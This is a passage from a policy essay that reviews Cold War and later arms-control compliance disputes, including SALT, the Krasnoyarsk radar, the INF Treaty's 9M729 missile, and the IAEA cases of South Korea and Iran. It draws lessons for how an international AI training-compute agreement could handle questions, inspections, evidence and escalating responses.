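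| Air-defence radar tracking ballistic missiles | US | The activity stopped |
| Net over a silo at a Soviet test range | US | The Soviets removed it |
| New missile-defence radar on Kamchatka | US | New agreement about what counts as a test range |
| Large new missile, the SS-19 | US | Moved to the SALT II negotiations |
| Shelters over American missile silos | USSR | The US shrank them, then stopped using them |
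| 177 disused American launchers | USSR | Explanation, then an exemption in SALT II |
| Dismantling of an American missile-defence site | USSR | Explanation, with photographs |

Most of these disputes ended with an explanation, a change in practice or a new agreed rule. For example, American intelligence noticed the new silos in 1973, and they would have broken the freeze if they had been meant for missiles. The Soviets said they were hardened posts for controlling launches. The United States closed the matter in early 1977, after its own intelligence had reached the same conclusion. The explanation settled the dispute because the Americans could check it, but the process took about four years.

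A change in practice can end a dispute without an admission, as happened with the air-defence radar. The ABM Treaty prohibited testing such radars in a missile-defence role. The Soviets denied doing so and pointed out that the treaty allowed them to use radars for safety at test ranges. Soon afterwards the Americans saw the activity stop. That removed the immediate worry, although the Soviets might have stopped because they had already collected the data they wanted.

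The commission could not supply a limit that the negotiators had failed to agree on. In 1972 the United States wanted to restrict the size of "light" missiles, but the Soviets refused to define a heavy one, so the American delegation announced its own definition on the last day of the talks. The largest light missile then had a volume of 69 cubic metres and the SS-19 had about 100, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978). The SS-19 contradicted the American statement but not the agreement, which limited only increases in silo dimensions, to 10–15%. The two sides had not clearly ruled out making a silo both 15% wider and 15% deeper, which would increase its volume by 52% (1.15³ = 1.52).

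Graybeal warned the senators that one government's statement doesn't bind the other, and that silence doesn't mean agreement. The same would apply to the unclear boundary between two training runs. If Washington announced that it would count a run and a refinement made a week later as one run, and Beijing said nothing, Washington would have no agreed rule to enforce.

### Shelters over missile silos

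The Soviets wanted each side to receive about as many questions as the other. Buchheim expected them to find a new complaint whenever their own conduct was getting too much attention. Graybeal thought they had raised the 177 disused American launchers partly to even out the number of questions. An AI commission should expect this too. If the United States asks about a Chinese data centre, China may soon ask about an American one, and may not really suspect a violation there.

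Graybeal considered one Soviet complaint legitimate. From 1973, American crews modernising Minuteman silos covered them with prefabricated shelters of about 2,700 square feet (250 square metres). Between four and twelve shelters were in use at any time, each for ten days to four weeks. The Soviets called this deliberate concealment, which the interim agreement prohibited if it impeded verification. The Americans replied that the shelters kept out the weather.

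Both sides may have been right, since a shelter that protects against snow also blocks a satellite's view. In early 1977 the United States reduced the size of the shelters by almost half, while maintaining that it had always complied. The Soviets said they still could not see properly. The Americans stopped using the shelters in May 1979, and the two governments wrote a rule against them into SALT II, which they signed that June but never brought into force.

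Nobody had to prove why the Americans had put up the shelters. This is a useful precedent for AI, because equipment installed at a data centre for an innocent purpose can also hinder monitoring. For instance, an operator might install batteries to steady its demand on the power grid and also hide the rhythm that power sensors use to detect training. A commission could agree on a meter behind the batteries without deciding whether the operator had meant to hide anything.

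### The launchers that the Soviets dismantled late

In the most informative case, the Soviets admitted a breach. Under the interim agreement, they could have more than 740 missile launchers on submarines only if they dismantled older launchers in exchange. The commission's procedures, in force from July 1974, gave them four months to do this from the day a new submarine began its sea trials. By early 1976 they should have dismantled 51 launchers, but they had not finished dismantling 41 of them.

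American officials had decided to raise the delay, but the Soviets acknowledged it first. They promised to finish by 1 June and accepted an American demand not to start any more sea trials of replacement submarines until they had finished. The State Department reported that they kept both promises. The newspaper columnist Jack Anderson, citing American intelligence, wrote that the Soviets did not finish until October and had lied about it in June. Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee only that they "did eventually get back on schedule", and the date is not clear from the public transcript, which has many deletions.

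Graybeal called the delay a clear violation of the procedures, and the only one he knew of. But he did not believe the Soviets had ever had too many working launchers, because the ones they had not finished dismantling could no longer fire missiles. The delay was a minor violation in the sense used here. The response suited it, because the pause in sea trials stopped the Soviets from gaining anything further by the delay, and the Americans added no punishment.

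The Soviets had also been frank the year before. American intelligence expected them to report six submarine launchers that required older launchers to be dismantled, but they reported 23, and the Americans later confirmed the higher figure. A CIA official at the hearing thought that the 1976 admission had been difficult and that only the top leadership could have authorised it. Still, the Soviets knew that American satellites were watching the silos and would probably reveal the delay. The case is good evidence that governments will report a breach they expect others to find, but much weaker evidence that they would report an oversized training run that nobody else could measure.

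### Whether secrecy hid cheating

Critics suspected that the commission was covering up Soviet violations. Melvin Laird, who had been defence secretary when the agreements were signed, wrote in *Reader's Digest* that the evidence of repeated and flagrant cheating was incontrovertible. The Heritage Foundation doubted that the Soviets would have risked building some 150 illegal missile silos in plain view, but it saw the small discrepancies in the dismantling work as a sign that they would take "incremental advantage" of any relaxation in American surveillance.

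Senator Edmund Muskie pointed out that the public heard specific charges of cheating but only a general assurance that the commission had resolved everything, so people were more inclined to believe the charges. Senator John Glenn feared that a president who had spent months promoting SALT II would not want to report a violation soon after the Senate approved it. Six congressional committees received any understandings the commission reached, but not the minutes of the meetings at which American officials discussed which suspicions to raise.

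The commissioners replied that Laird had exaggerated. Graybeal knew of no Soviet violation of the SALT I agreements themselves, as opposed to the dismantling procedures. Buchheim said that in every case the questioned practice had stopped or later information had removed the concern. Graybeal also disagreed with Glenn about the incentives, arguing that anyone who believed in an arms agreement would raise doubts early because an unanswered question would "become a boil and undermine the agreement". The privacy rule gave neither commissioner a veto over what Washington published. The United States had released a paper on compliance in February 1978, and the Soviets objected the following month.

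Both men were defending their own work, but their answer is convincing about the questions they raised, because American intelligence could often check whether a practice had stopped. It is less convincing about suspicions that officials chose not to raise, because few people outside the government could know about them. An AI commission could reduce this problem by keeping its discussions private but publishing the outcome of each closed case. Graybeal thought that publishing the results, though not the discussions, was worth reconsidering. Each government could also show a small legislative committee the suspicions it had decided to drop.

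### A red box on a missile

A commission can also help two governments avoid a dispute neither wants. START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons in force from 1994 to 2009, prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. A new type could carry more, but it had to differ substantially from existing types so that neither side could get around the ban by renaming a missile.

Russia did more or less that, according to Podvig and Woolf. Its older multiple-warhead missiles were nearing the end of their lives, and the only long-range land-based missile it was producing, the Topol-M, carried a single warhead. In 2007 Russia tested a Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf think this would normally have been a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds more warheads than it otherwise could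 have.

The United States apparently made a political decision not to object. Inspectors still could not tell the two missiles apart, so the treaty's commission agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint or something similar and fix a red box to the front of the missile's canister.

There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. Russia was replacing warheads it was about to lose through age. It tested the missile openly, inspectors could count the new missiles once they had the red box, and the treaty had only two years left. A formal accusation might have damaged the inspections without stopping the missile.

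But the paint and the box solved only the problem of identification. They did not stop either side from putting more warheads on an existing missile, which the treaty was also supposed to prevent. On Podvig and Woolf's account, the RS-24 was a breach that the United States tolerated, and the commission made it look like compliance. Tolerating it may have been wise. Still, while a commission should have the power to change how the parties check a limit, changing the limit itself should require an open amendment.

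An AI commission could easily make the same mistake. The draft by Scher and colleagues caps further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of what it allows for a new one. A developer could slightly change an existing model, rename it and ask for the larger allowance. If the commission treated the model as new because it had a different label in the register, developers could get around the cap even though inspectors could still identify the model.

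### Asking under the chemical weapons and test-ban treaties

Treaties with many members also let one state ask another for an explanation. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that receives a formal request has ten days to answer. Chalmers and Wingo (2024), in *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, report that Britain preferred to ask informally. In 2003 it told the other members that it had so far asked all its questions in confidence, and that it had usually received written answers and then held talks. Some states corrected their declarations, and some invited British officials to visit a site. In other cases Britain accepted that it would never be certain, because the records no longer existed.

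Formal requests have a worse record. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, 45 states used the convention to ask Russia what it had done about it. Russia called their suspicions far-fetched, circulated confidential correspondence and sent back questions of its own. In October 2023, Germany and six other states asked whether Russia had used riot control agents in combat in Ukraine. Russia denied it and questioned Germany in return. Neither matter had been resolved by May 2024. This record suggests that an AI agreement should leave room for an informal question first, although the formal procedure may not have caused the failures, because governments tend to save it for cases in which relations are already bad.

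The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which is not in force, has shorter deadlines. A state must answer another's question within 48 hours, and the process takes up to 96 hours if the question goes through the treaty's council. During the negotiations, some governments wanted to require such questions before any inspection, while others feared that the traces of a test would fade in the meantime. The final text encourages states to ask first "whenever possible". A state that requests an inspection without doing so must explain why. Encouraging questions without requiring them would suit an AI agreement well, because the evidence of a training run can also disappear quickly.

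### Deadlines and inspections in the AI draft

The commission of the 1970s would be far too slow for a training run. Five months passed between its seventh and eighth sessions, long enough for six runs like the 23-day example. Under Article XI of Scher and colleagues' draft, a state with a concern notifies the other state, the Director-General and the Executive Council. The other state must acknowledge this within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days. Scher and colleagues halved that because AI moves quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

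If the answer is unsatisfactory, the concerned state can ask the Council to help or to order a challenge inspection. The three treaties differ greatly in how they decide on one:

| Agreement | Time to answer a question | Decision on an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | Goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council object |
| Test-ban treaty | 48 hours | Needs 30 of the council's 51 votes |
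| AI draft | 5 days | Needs consensus in the Council |

Once the Council has agreed, the host must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. That would catch somebody driving away with a rack of chips, but not somebody sending the model over a network. Both the inspected state and the state that made the request must approve the team, so the host could also delay the inspection by rejecting inspectors. The technical body is supposed to prevent this by keeping lists of inspectors both sides have already accepted.

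The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country. This is generous compared with the three or seven that Moscow and Washington argued over in 1963. Even if all 29 alarms in the earlier example came from one country, 20 inspections would cover about two-thirds of them. The main obstacle is still the Council's consensus rule, which the United States and China can each use to block inspections at home or in a friendly country.

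The quota therefore adds little protection for the two founding members. A quota normally protects a state from harassment by inspectors it cannot refuse, but each founder can already veto any inspection. Negotiators could give each founder the right to perhaps five inspections a year that the other could not block, and require consensus for the rest. Each would then have a reason to save those requests for serious suspicions. Either government might still turn inspectors away at the site, but doing so would break the agreement, whereas a veto in the Council is legal.

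### The example run on this timetable

Suppose that another government becomes suspicious of the example site on the tenth day of the run and sends its question at once. If the site is really working at 60% utilisation, it has used about 5.2×10²³ FLOP, just over half the limit. The deadlines then fall as follows:

| Event | Day of the run |
|---|---|
| Question sent | 10 |
| Acknowledgement due | 11.5 |
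| Clarification due | 15 |
| Access, if the Council agrees immediately | 16 |
| Run passes 10²⁴ FLOP at 60% | 19.3 |
| Access, if the Council takes four days | 20 |
| Run ends | 23.1 |

The Council must decide within about three days for inspectors to arrive before the run breaks the limit. If it takes more than a week, they arrive after the run has finished. The articles on disputes and inspections set no deadline for the Council's decision, so a government could delay the inspection past the end of the run without voting against it. The test-ban treaty gives its council 96 hours to decide. An AI agreement would also need a deadline, probably a shorter one.

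Even with an immediate decision, the other government has to send its question by day 13.3 for inspectors to arrive before the run crosses the limit. By then the site has used only 6.9×10²³ FLOP at 60%, so the run is still within the limit on either reading. The government can't truthfully allege an excess yet, but it can raise an "ambiguous situation", which Article XI allows, as SALT I did. It could also request an inspection when it sends the question, since the draft doesn't require it to wait for the answer.

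A faster response is possible at a declared site. Under Article VII, the operator must switch off its chips if the technical body concludes that it cannot adequately verify what they are doing. An innocent operator shut down from day 10 to day 15 would lose 120,000 chip-hours, about a fifth of the run. Letting the site continue until day 19 would be less disruptive, and the site would still be within the limit then, even at 60%. It would be paused on day 19 only if the question remained open, so an operator that answered on time would lose no chip-hours.

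The two governments could settle the matter as the old commission did. The operator might show its job records and let the technical body rerun a sample of the work, which would confirm or refute the 40% figure. Or the operator might agree to stop at 10²⁴ FLOP without conceding that it had planned to go further. The governments might also agree on a new rule that operators must file a corrected estimate whenever a software change speeds up a run, which would prevent similar disputes. If the accused government denied everything and blocked the inspection, the other would have to decide how much of its evidence to show and to whom.

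## Showing the evidence and declaring a violation

When private questions fail, a government may accuse another publicly, and must then decide how much evidence to show. Other governments are unlikely to act on an accusation they can't check, but evidence often reveals how the accuser got it. If the United States published an intercepted message about an oversized training run, China would learn which channel American agencies were reading and stop using it.

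Governments sometimes accept that loss. Ifft mentions the pictures Adlai Stevenson showed at the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis, and the intercepted communications of Soviet fighters when they shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. Such disclosures are rare, and Ifft suggests a compromise in which a government tells international inspectors, who can then collect and publish their own evidence, where to look but not how it knows. The inspectors would have less reason to believe an unexplained tip, but over time they would learn which governments' tips were reliable.

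Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States promised UN inspectors incriminating information about Iraq but failed to provide any. Ifft writes that the United States either released only part of what it had or had nothing to release. Nobody found the alleged weapons afterwards, so other governments have good reason to doubt evidence they cannot see.

The draft AI agreement would require the technical body to pass everything it learns to both founding members, so a US tip about a Chinese site could reach the Chinese government before inspectors reached the site. Negotiators could exempt tips from this rule until the inspection is over.

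### A radar in the wrong place

The ABM Treaty let each side build radars to warn of a missile attack, but only on the edge of its territory and facing outward. An inland radar might also help guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence, which the treaty banned. According to *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), negotiators cared so much about radars because a state could stockpile interceptors secretly and deploy them quickly, but a large radar took five to seven years to build and was impossible to hide from satellites. An illegal radar would therefore give the earliest warning that a state was preparing such a defence.

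In July 1983, American intelligence discovered a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. It stood more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced northeast, across 4,600 km of Soviet territory. The United States raised the radar in the Standing Consultative Commission within a few months and made its accusation public in January 1984. The Soviets answered that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and that nobody could judge its purpose until it was operating.

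The radar's design did not fit the Soviet claim that it was for tracking objects in space. A radar for that purpose has a face angled upward, but this one pointed at the horizon, as an early-warning radar must. In the US State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 313*, Reagan's instructions for a 1988 review of the treaty rely mainly on the radar's location, direction and angle. The United States could make this case without exposing a valuable source, because the Soviets already knew that American satellites photographed Siberia.

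The radar's military value was doubtful. Podvig and Woolf think it was unsuitable for guiding interceptors and could not have contributed much to a national defence. The CIA concluded in 1986 that the radar's main function was to detect and track missiles, and that it closed the last gap in the Soviet warning network. But some Defense Department officials thought the site ideal for guiding interceptors.

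Former Soviet officials later said the site was chosen for economic reasons. A legal site at Norilsk, in the far north, would have meant building on permafrost without proper road or rail links. *Krasnoyarsk* (Krepon, 2019) quotes two former Soviet arms-control experts, who wrote that "the economic rationale proved the determining factor". According to Koch and colleagues, Russian commentators say Moscow expected the Americans to find the radar quickly and accept it as a technical violation.

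In 1987 the Soviets let three members of the US Congress visit the site. The visitors judged the radar badly suited to guiding interceptors, which was the worst American suspicion, and to tracking objects in space, which was the Soviet excuse. They said that its location and orientation conflicted with the treaty, but that it was not yet a violation because construction was at an early stage. The visit didn't settle the dispute, but it gave the public an account of the radar that came from neither the Soviet government nor the Reagan administration.

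The Soviets meanwhile tried to bargain. In 1988 they offered to remove the radar's equipment if both sides promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty, and then offered to turn the site into an international space centre. The United States insisted on demolition and said that it could not conclude the START treaty, then under negotiation, while the radar stood. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet parliament that the radar was a "clear violation" and that the leadership had needed four years to learn the truth. Koch and colleagues don't believe it took the leadership that long, since Shevardnadze had co-signed guidance on how to negotiate about the radar in 1987.

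Koch and colleagues attribute Gorbachev's decision to give up the radar to American firmness and his wish for better relations with the West. The United States held firm on demolition, but not on its threats. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements "an essential prerequisite" for new ones, and nine months later he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. Washington also threatened to consider declaring a material breach, but never declared one. Gorbachev probably gave up the radar mainly because he wanted START. Stefanovich, in *The Enduring Complexity of Compliance Disputes*, adds that Moscow wanted to keep the United States in the ABM Treaty, which constrained Reagan's missile defence programme.

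### A missile that Washington would not name

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Its inspections ended in 2001, leaving each side with only its own intelligence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, American officials had noticed worrying Russian activity by 2008. They raised it with Moscow in May 2013 and publicly accused Russia in July 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, but did not identify the missile.

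The treaty's commission did not discuss the matter until November 2016, a month before Russia apparently began to deploy the missile. CSIS's *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* reports that an American official, Christopher Ford, finally named it as the 9M729 on 29 November 2017. On 20 October 2018 Donald Trump announced that the United States would leave the treaty. The public explanation of how Russia had broken it came about a month later.

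The INF Treaty allowed either side to test a missile from a fixed launcher on land, at any range, if it meant to put the missile on a ship or aircraft. Coats said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* that Russia tested the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, and then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at less than 500 km. Each test looked legal by itself, so the violation depended on both launchers having fired the same missile.

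Proving that would require detailed knowledge of what each launcher had fired, which satellite pictures of a building could not provide. According to The Diplomat (2018), this complication partly explained why the Obama administration had not released a "smoking gun". Coats gave another reason for caution, saying that Russia kept demanding more information to work out how the Americans had detected the missile.

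The two governments disagree about how much Washington disclosed privately. The State Department said it had given Russia the names of the companies involved, the Russian designation of the launcher vehicle and the coordinates of the tests. Stefanovich, a researcher in Moscow, reports Russia's position that the United States showed no solid evidence, even in private. Both accounts could be true, because coordinates identify a test but don't prove which missile flew in it. Podvig and Woolf write that Washington apparently had convincing evidence that the missiles were identical, and that it showed it to some NATO allies but never to Russia or the public.

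After the United States named the missile, Russia acknowledged that it existed but said that its longest flight had covered less than 480 km. In January 2019 Russia offered to demonstrate this if the United States would demonstrate that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia destroy the missile and its launchers. Russia then displayed the missile's canister to journalists and military attachés, but the United States did not attend.

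Neither the display nor a short flight could have shown whether the missile complied with the treaty. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before it ran out of fuel, so a missile could fly 480 km in a test and still be illegal. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile |
|---|---|---|
| First raised in private | 1983 | 2013 |
| Public accusation | January 1984 | July 2014 |
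| Public account of the breach | With the accusation | November 2018 |
| Accused state's explanation | It tracks objects in space | Its range is under 500 km |
| What outsiders saw | The site, in 1987 | A canister, in 2019 |
| Result | Soviet promise to dismantle it, 1989 | End of the treaty, 2019 |

### Accusations in the other direction

In both disputes the accused state had complaints of its own. The Soviets said that new American radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in Britain broke the ABM Treaty because they were not on the edge of American territory. The Americans replied that they were modernising older radars that the treaty had allowed to stay. Podvig and Woolf think the Soviet complaint had some technical merit. In 1985 the Soviets offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the Americans stopped at Thule and Fylingdales, but the Americans refused.

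Russia's complaints under the INF Treaty concerned armed drones, the target missiles the United States used to test its defences, and the launchers in Romania. Stefanovich points out that some of these complaints predate the 9M729 accusation, since Russia had raised target missiles in 1999 and drones in the early 2000s. The treaty's commission then did not meet between 2003 and 2016. Soon after the treaty ended, the United States test-fired a cruise missile on land from the type of launcher it had in Romania. This supports the Russian claim that such launchers could fire cruise missiles, though it doesn't show that the ones in Romania were ready to do so.

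A government may raise a complaint for tactical reasons and still be right. An AI commission should therefore examine each complaint on its own evidence and with its own deadline. Trading one complaint for another would treat a clear breach and an arguable one as equivalent. Ignoring a later complaint because of its timing would also be a mistake. By 2014, for example, Russia could point to grievances that had gone unresolved for over a decade.

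### Whether sharing the facts would have saved the INF Treaty

Podvig and Woolf attribute the different outcomes partly to whether the two sides agreed on the facts. Both sides knew where the Krasnoyarsk radar stood and which way it faced, so they could argue about whether it was legal, but they never agreed on which missile had flown in which test. The Obama administration also seemed to want Russia to admit a violation before discussing remedies, while Russia said it did not know what the Americans were complaining about. But Podvig and Woolf consider political commitment to arms control the main factor, and by 2018 neither government had much of it.

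The other explanation is that Russia had decided to keep the missile. Coats believed that Russia wanted to keep the United States constrained while quietly deploying the 9M729. Krepon suspects that the Russian General Staff wanted to recover weapons Gorbachev had given away and that Vladimir Putin agreed, but calls this view speculative. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* lists earlier signs of dissatisfaction. A Russian defence minister tentatively raised leaving the treaty in 2005, and officials expressed further doubts in 2007. Stefanovich answers that leaving was never official policy and that Russia sought a technical solution until early 2019.

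The timing favours the second explanation. Coats dates the missile's development to the mid-2000s, years before the United States complained, so poor disclosure can't be the reason Russia built it. If Coats's account of the tests is right, the people who planned them knew the rule well and designed the programme around it. The Krasnoyarsk case suggests that shared facts are not enough to make a state admit a violation, because the Soviets denied one for six years while everyone could see the radar.

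Evidence from Ukraine has since strengthened the American case. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quotes a senior Ukrainian official as saying that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August of that year. A military source told Reuters that one had flown more than 1,200 km. Reuters also examined pictures of fragments marked "9M729" from an attack on a village more than 600 km from Russian territory, and an outside expert found the parts consistent with that missile. Russia had six years to modify the missile after the treaty ended, so this evidence doesn't quite prove the range of the version it tested earlier, but it makes the claim of a range under 500 km much harder to believe.

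Earlier disclosure might still have been worthwhile, because evidence can persuade people other than the violator. Prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, could judge the Soviet story about Krasnoyarsk for themselves, and they publicly rejected it. Russia, by contrast, could complain for years that Washington had shown no evidence, which was largely true of what the public had seen. An early technical discussion might also have addressed the problem before Russia had deployed battalions of the missile and had more to lose by giving it up.

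More than four years passed between the public accusation and the explanation, far too long for a dispute over a 23-day training run. A government that expects to make accusations under an AI agreement should decide in advance which kinds of evidence it is willing to release.

### Who declares a violation

Under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, each side decided for itself whether the other had complied. Ifft notes that the State Department's annual compliance reports sometimes use the word "violation", whereas international organisations usually speak of "non-compliance". When one side judges alone, the accused cannot veto the verdict, but nobody else has to accept it.

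Treaties with many members usually leave collective judgments to a council or board of states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the members' Executive Council considers cases of non-compliance. At the IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, inspectors and the Director General report the facts, and a Board of Governors made up of member states decides whether they amount to non-compliance. Smaller states depend on such bodies. Ifft asks how Bolivia, for example, could make an informed decision about technical activities in Iran.

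Ifft also thinks that most of the world trusts a respected international body more than it trusts any single country, especially since the Iraq war. But such a body may not have all the information that national intelligence agencies have, so it can be more willing to declare a violation than to certify compliance.

Under the draft AI agreement's consensus rule, the United States and China would each have to declare the other's violations on its own. The technical body could still make those declarations more credible by publishing what it had established, such as a run's total FLOP and the margin of error. Governments could then argue about the legal consequences without also disputing the measurements.

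### South Korea and Iran before the IAEA

States that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. In 2004 South Korea admitted a very small breach of this duty. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) dates the admission to 23 August, in connection with the country's first declaration under an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access. South Korea's protocol had come into force that February.

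Scientists at a South Korean institute enriched uranium with lasers in 2000. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that the institute did not tell its own ministry until late June 2004, and apparently thought it could conceal the work because the amount was so small. According to the IAEA (2004), the government said it had not known about the work. The new declaration seems to have led the institute to disclose it.

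The scientists had produced about 200 milligrams of enriched uranium. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, citing Reuters, reported that the enrichment averaged about 10% and reached a maximum of 77%, close to weapons grade. At the average level, the sample contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The IAEA's rough figure for one bomb is 25 kg, more than a million times as much. South Korea also admitted to older experiments, including the separation of less than a gram of plutonium in the early 1980s.

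On 26 November 2004 the Board endorsed its chair's conclusion that the failure to report was a serious concern, but that the quantities were not significant and nothing suggested the experiments had continued (IAEA 2004). The Board made no formal finding of non-compliance. It would have had to report such a finding to the UN Security Council, as the Arms Control Association pointed out.

Iran's case was larger, and an Iranian opposition group in exile brought it to light by revealing two secret sites in August 2002. The country had hidden its programme for almost two decades, according to VOA's *IAEA Considers Action on Countries' Failure to Report Nuclear Activities* (2004). After the group's disclosure, inspectors learned that Iran had imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium in 1991 without declaring it and secretly experimented with conversion, enrichment and plutonium.

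The Board did not refer Iran immediately either. PBS NewsHour's *IAEA Censures Iran for Secret Nuclear Efforts* (2003) reported that the Board censured Iran in November 2003 and warned that it would not tolerate further failures. Iran suspended enrichment while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany, but resumed converting uranium in August 2005. The following month the Board found Iran in non-compliance, by 22 votes to one with twelve abstentions, and in February 2006 it reported Iran to the Security Council.

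Critics saw favouritism towards an American ally. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) argues that South Korea had admitted to everything Iran was found to have done up to 2003, and had enriched uranium to a level that pointed more clearly to weapons. The comparison is fair on the kinds of breach but leaves out scale. Iran was building an underground plant at Natanz for tens of thousands of centrifuges, while South Korea's experiments had not gone beyond laboratory scale.

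Politics influenced the arguments both for and against referring South Korea. Western diplomats said that the country "would lose face" if the Board referred it, according to another report in Dawn, which also observed that sparing Seoul would weaken the American case against Iran. The Vindicator's *South Korea produced uranium* quotes a diplomat who thought Washington might push for a referral because it would set a precedent. South Korea could have faced a harsher response to its 200 milligrams because of what Iran had done.

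The Board was probably right to treat the two countries differently, but it did so badly. The duty to declare nuclear material applies even to small amounts. The small quantity and South Korea's cooperation were reasons for a milder response, but the Board used them to avoid saying whether South Korea had complied. The Board had set a better example in March 2004, when it found Libya in non-compliance, praised Libya for cooperating, and reported the case to the Security Council for information only.

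The South Korean case closely resembles cases that would often arise under an AI agreement. An institute committed a minor violation, hid it from its own ministry, and came forward when a new declaration was due. If an official finding automatically sent such a case to the highest political level, a council would be tempted not to make one. An AI agreement should require that every proven breach be recorded, including trivial ones, and that the response be decided separately.

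### What AI evidence a government could show

A large data centre is as visible from the outside as the Krasnoyarsk radar. The activity inside is more like the 9M729 tests, because two activities can each look legal but be illegal together. For instance, to count a training run and a refinement made a week later as one illegal run, an accuser would have to show that both involved the same model, much as Washington had to show that both launchers had fired the same missile.

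AI inspectors could check whether one training run continued from another without seeing the model. A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and two different files almost never produce the same one. If the file at the end of the first run has the same hash as the file at the start of the second, they are the same model. The hash reveals nothing useful about how the model works. A cheat could defeat this check by changing a single number in the file, which would change the hash completely. Inspectors would then need to compare the two models on a computer that both sides trusted, and report only whether one came from the other.

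Other evidence differs in how much it reveals:

| Evidence | Possible audience | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Everyone | Little that rivals don't already know |
| A yes-or-no result from a trusted computer | Everyone | Very little, if the computer is secure |
| Hashes of model files | All parties | Almost nothing |
| Chip-hours and total FLOP | All parties | How much computing power the site has |
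| Training code, data and the model | Approved inspectors, on site | The developer's main secrets |
| Intercepts and informants' reports | Close allies | The source |

For the example run, the cloud provider's bill and a rerun of the training work could show whether the site had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical body could publish that result and keep the code confidential. A rival would still learn something about the country's computing capacity from the bill, which is Daley's objection to detailed monitoring, but the bill would reveal far less than the model would.

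Evidence about who ordered the run would be harder to share, because it would often come from messages or informants. The accuser could at least deposit a hash of this material with the technical body when it first asked its question. If it later released the material, everyone could use the hash to check that the accuser hadn't altered or invented it in the meantime, but not whether it was true.

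### How much proof each response needs

International courts require more proof when the charge is graver. In the 1949 case about mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice accepted circumstantial evidence only if it left "no room for reasonable doubt". In the 2007 genocide case, it required evidence that was "fully conclusive". Governments deciding whether to send a warning can't wait for that much proof, and they have often expressed degrees of confidence instead. The United States reported in 1984 that the Krasnoyarsk radar "almost certainly" broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in 1985 that it was a violation, and in 1988 that it was a significant violation of a central element.

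A simple calculation can help to set the standard. Suppose a response does an amount of good *B* if the violation is real and an amount of harm *F* if the accused is innocent. If the probability of a violation is *p*, responding is worthwhile when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which means that *p* must be above *F* / (*F* + *B*). The values below are only illustrations:

| Response | Harm if innocent (*F*) | Good if guilty (*B*) | Probability needed |
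|---|---|---|---|
| Private question | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Formal warning | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Penalty | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Withdrawal | 19 | 1 | 95% |

With these values, the single alarm from the earlier example, which is 15% likely to be real, would justify only a private question. If two independent tests agreed, the alarm would be 77% likely to be real, which is barely enough to justify a penalty. If the tests shared one-tenth of their false alarms, that likelihood would fall to 53%, enough only for a warning.

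The probability used to justify a penalty also has to be that of the specific claim the penalty depends on. A government that was 90% sure of the excess but only 66% sure of the whole accusation, as in the earlier calculation, could justify a penalty that depended only on the excess, such as making the operator give up the model. It would need more evidence to penalize the accused government for a deliberate act.

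A temporary pause needs much less proof than a penalty, because an innocent operator loses only time. The draft requires chips to be shut down if the technical body cannot verify them, which in effect reverses the burden of proof. That is reasonable for a shutdown of a few days. If a shutdown lasted for months, a false alarm could do as much damage as a penalty, so the standard of proof should be higher.

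Whether to withdraw depends on the likely consequences as well as the strength of the evidence. If a rival were close to building a dangerous system, staying in the agreement could be disastrous, and a government might reasonably leave with much less than 95% certainty. But after a minor violation, leaving may do no good even if the violation is certain. A state that withdrew over the 60% run, for example, would free its rival to train models of any size.

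## Responses that rise in steps

Governments have many options between ignoring a minor violation and leaving the agreement over it. If negotiators rank these options by severity before a dispute begins, governments don't have to improvise a penalty during it. *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties* (Dunworth, 2019) calls such a sequence a compliance "ladder" and points out that moving up it takes continued political support as well as a formal procedure.

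*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) listed the escalating steps for responding to violations of a halt to AI development among its open research questions. Other proposals now supply most of these steps. Baker and colleagues cover doubtful findings in an appendix, and Scher and colleagues cover proven violations in their draft.

### From a question to a pause

Baker and colleagues start with a request for clarification, such as the private question a government might send about the example run. Asking takes almost no effort.

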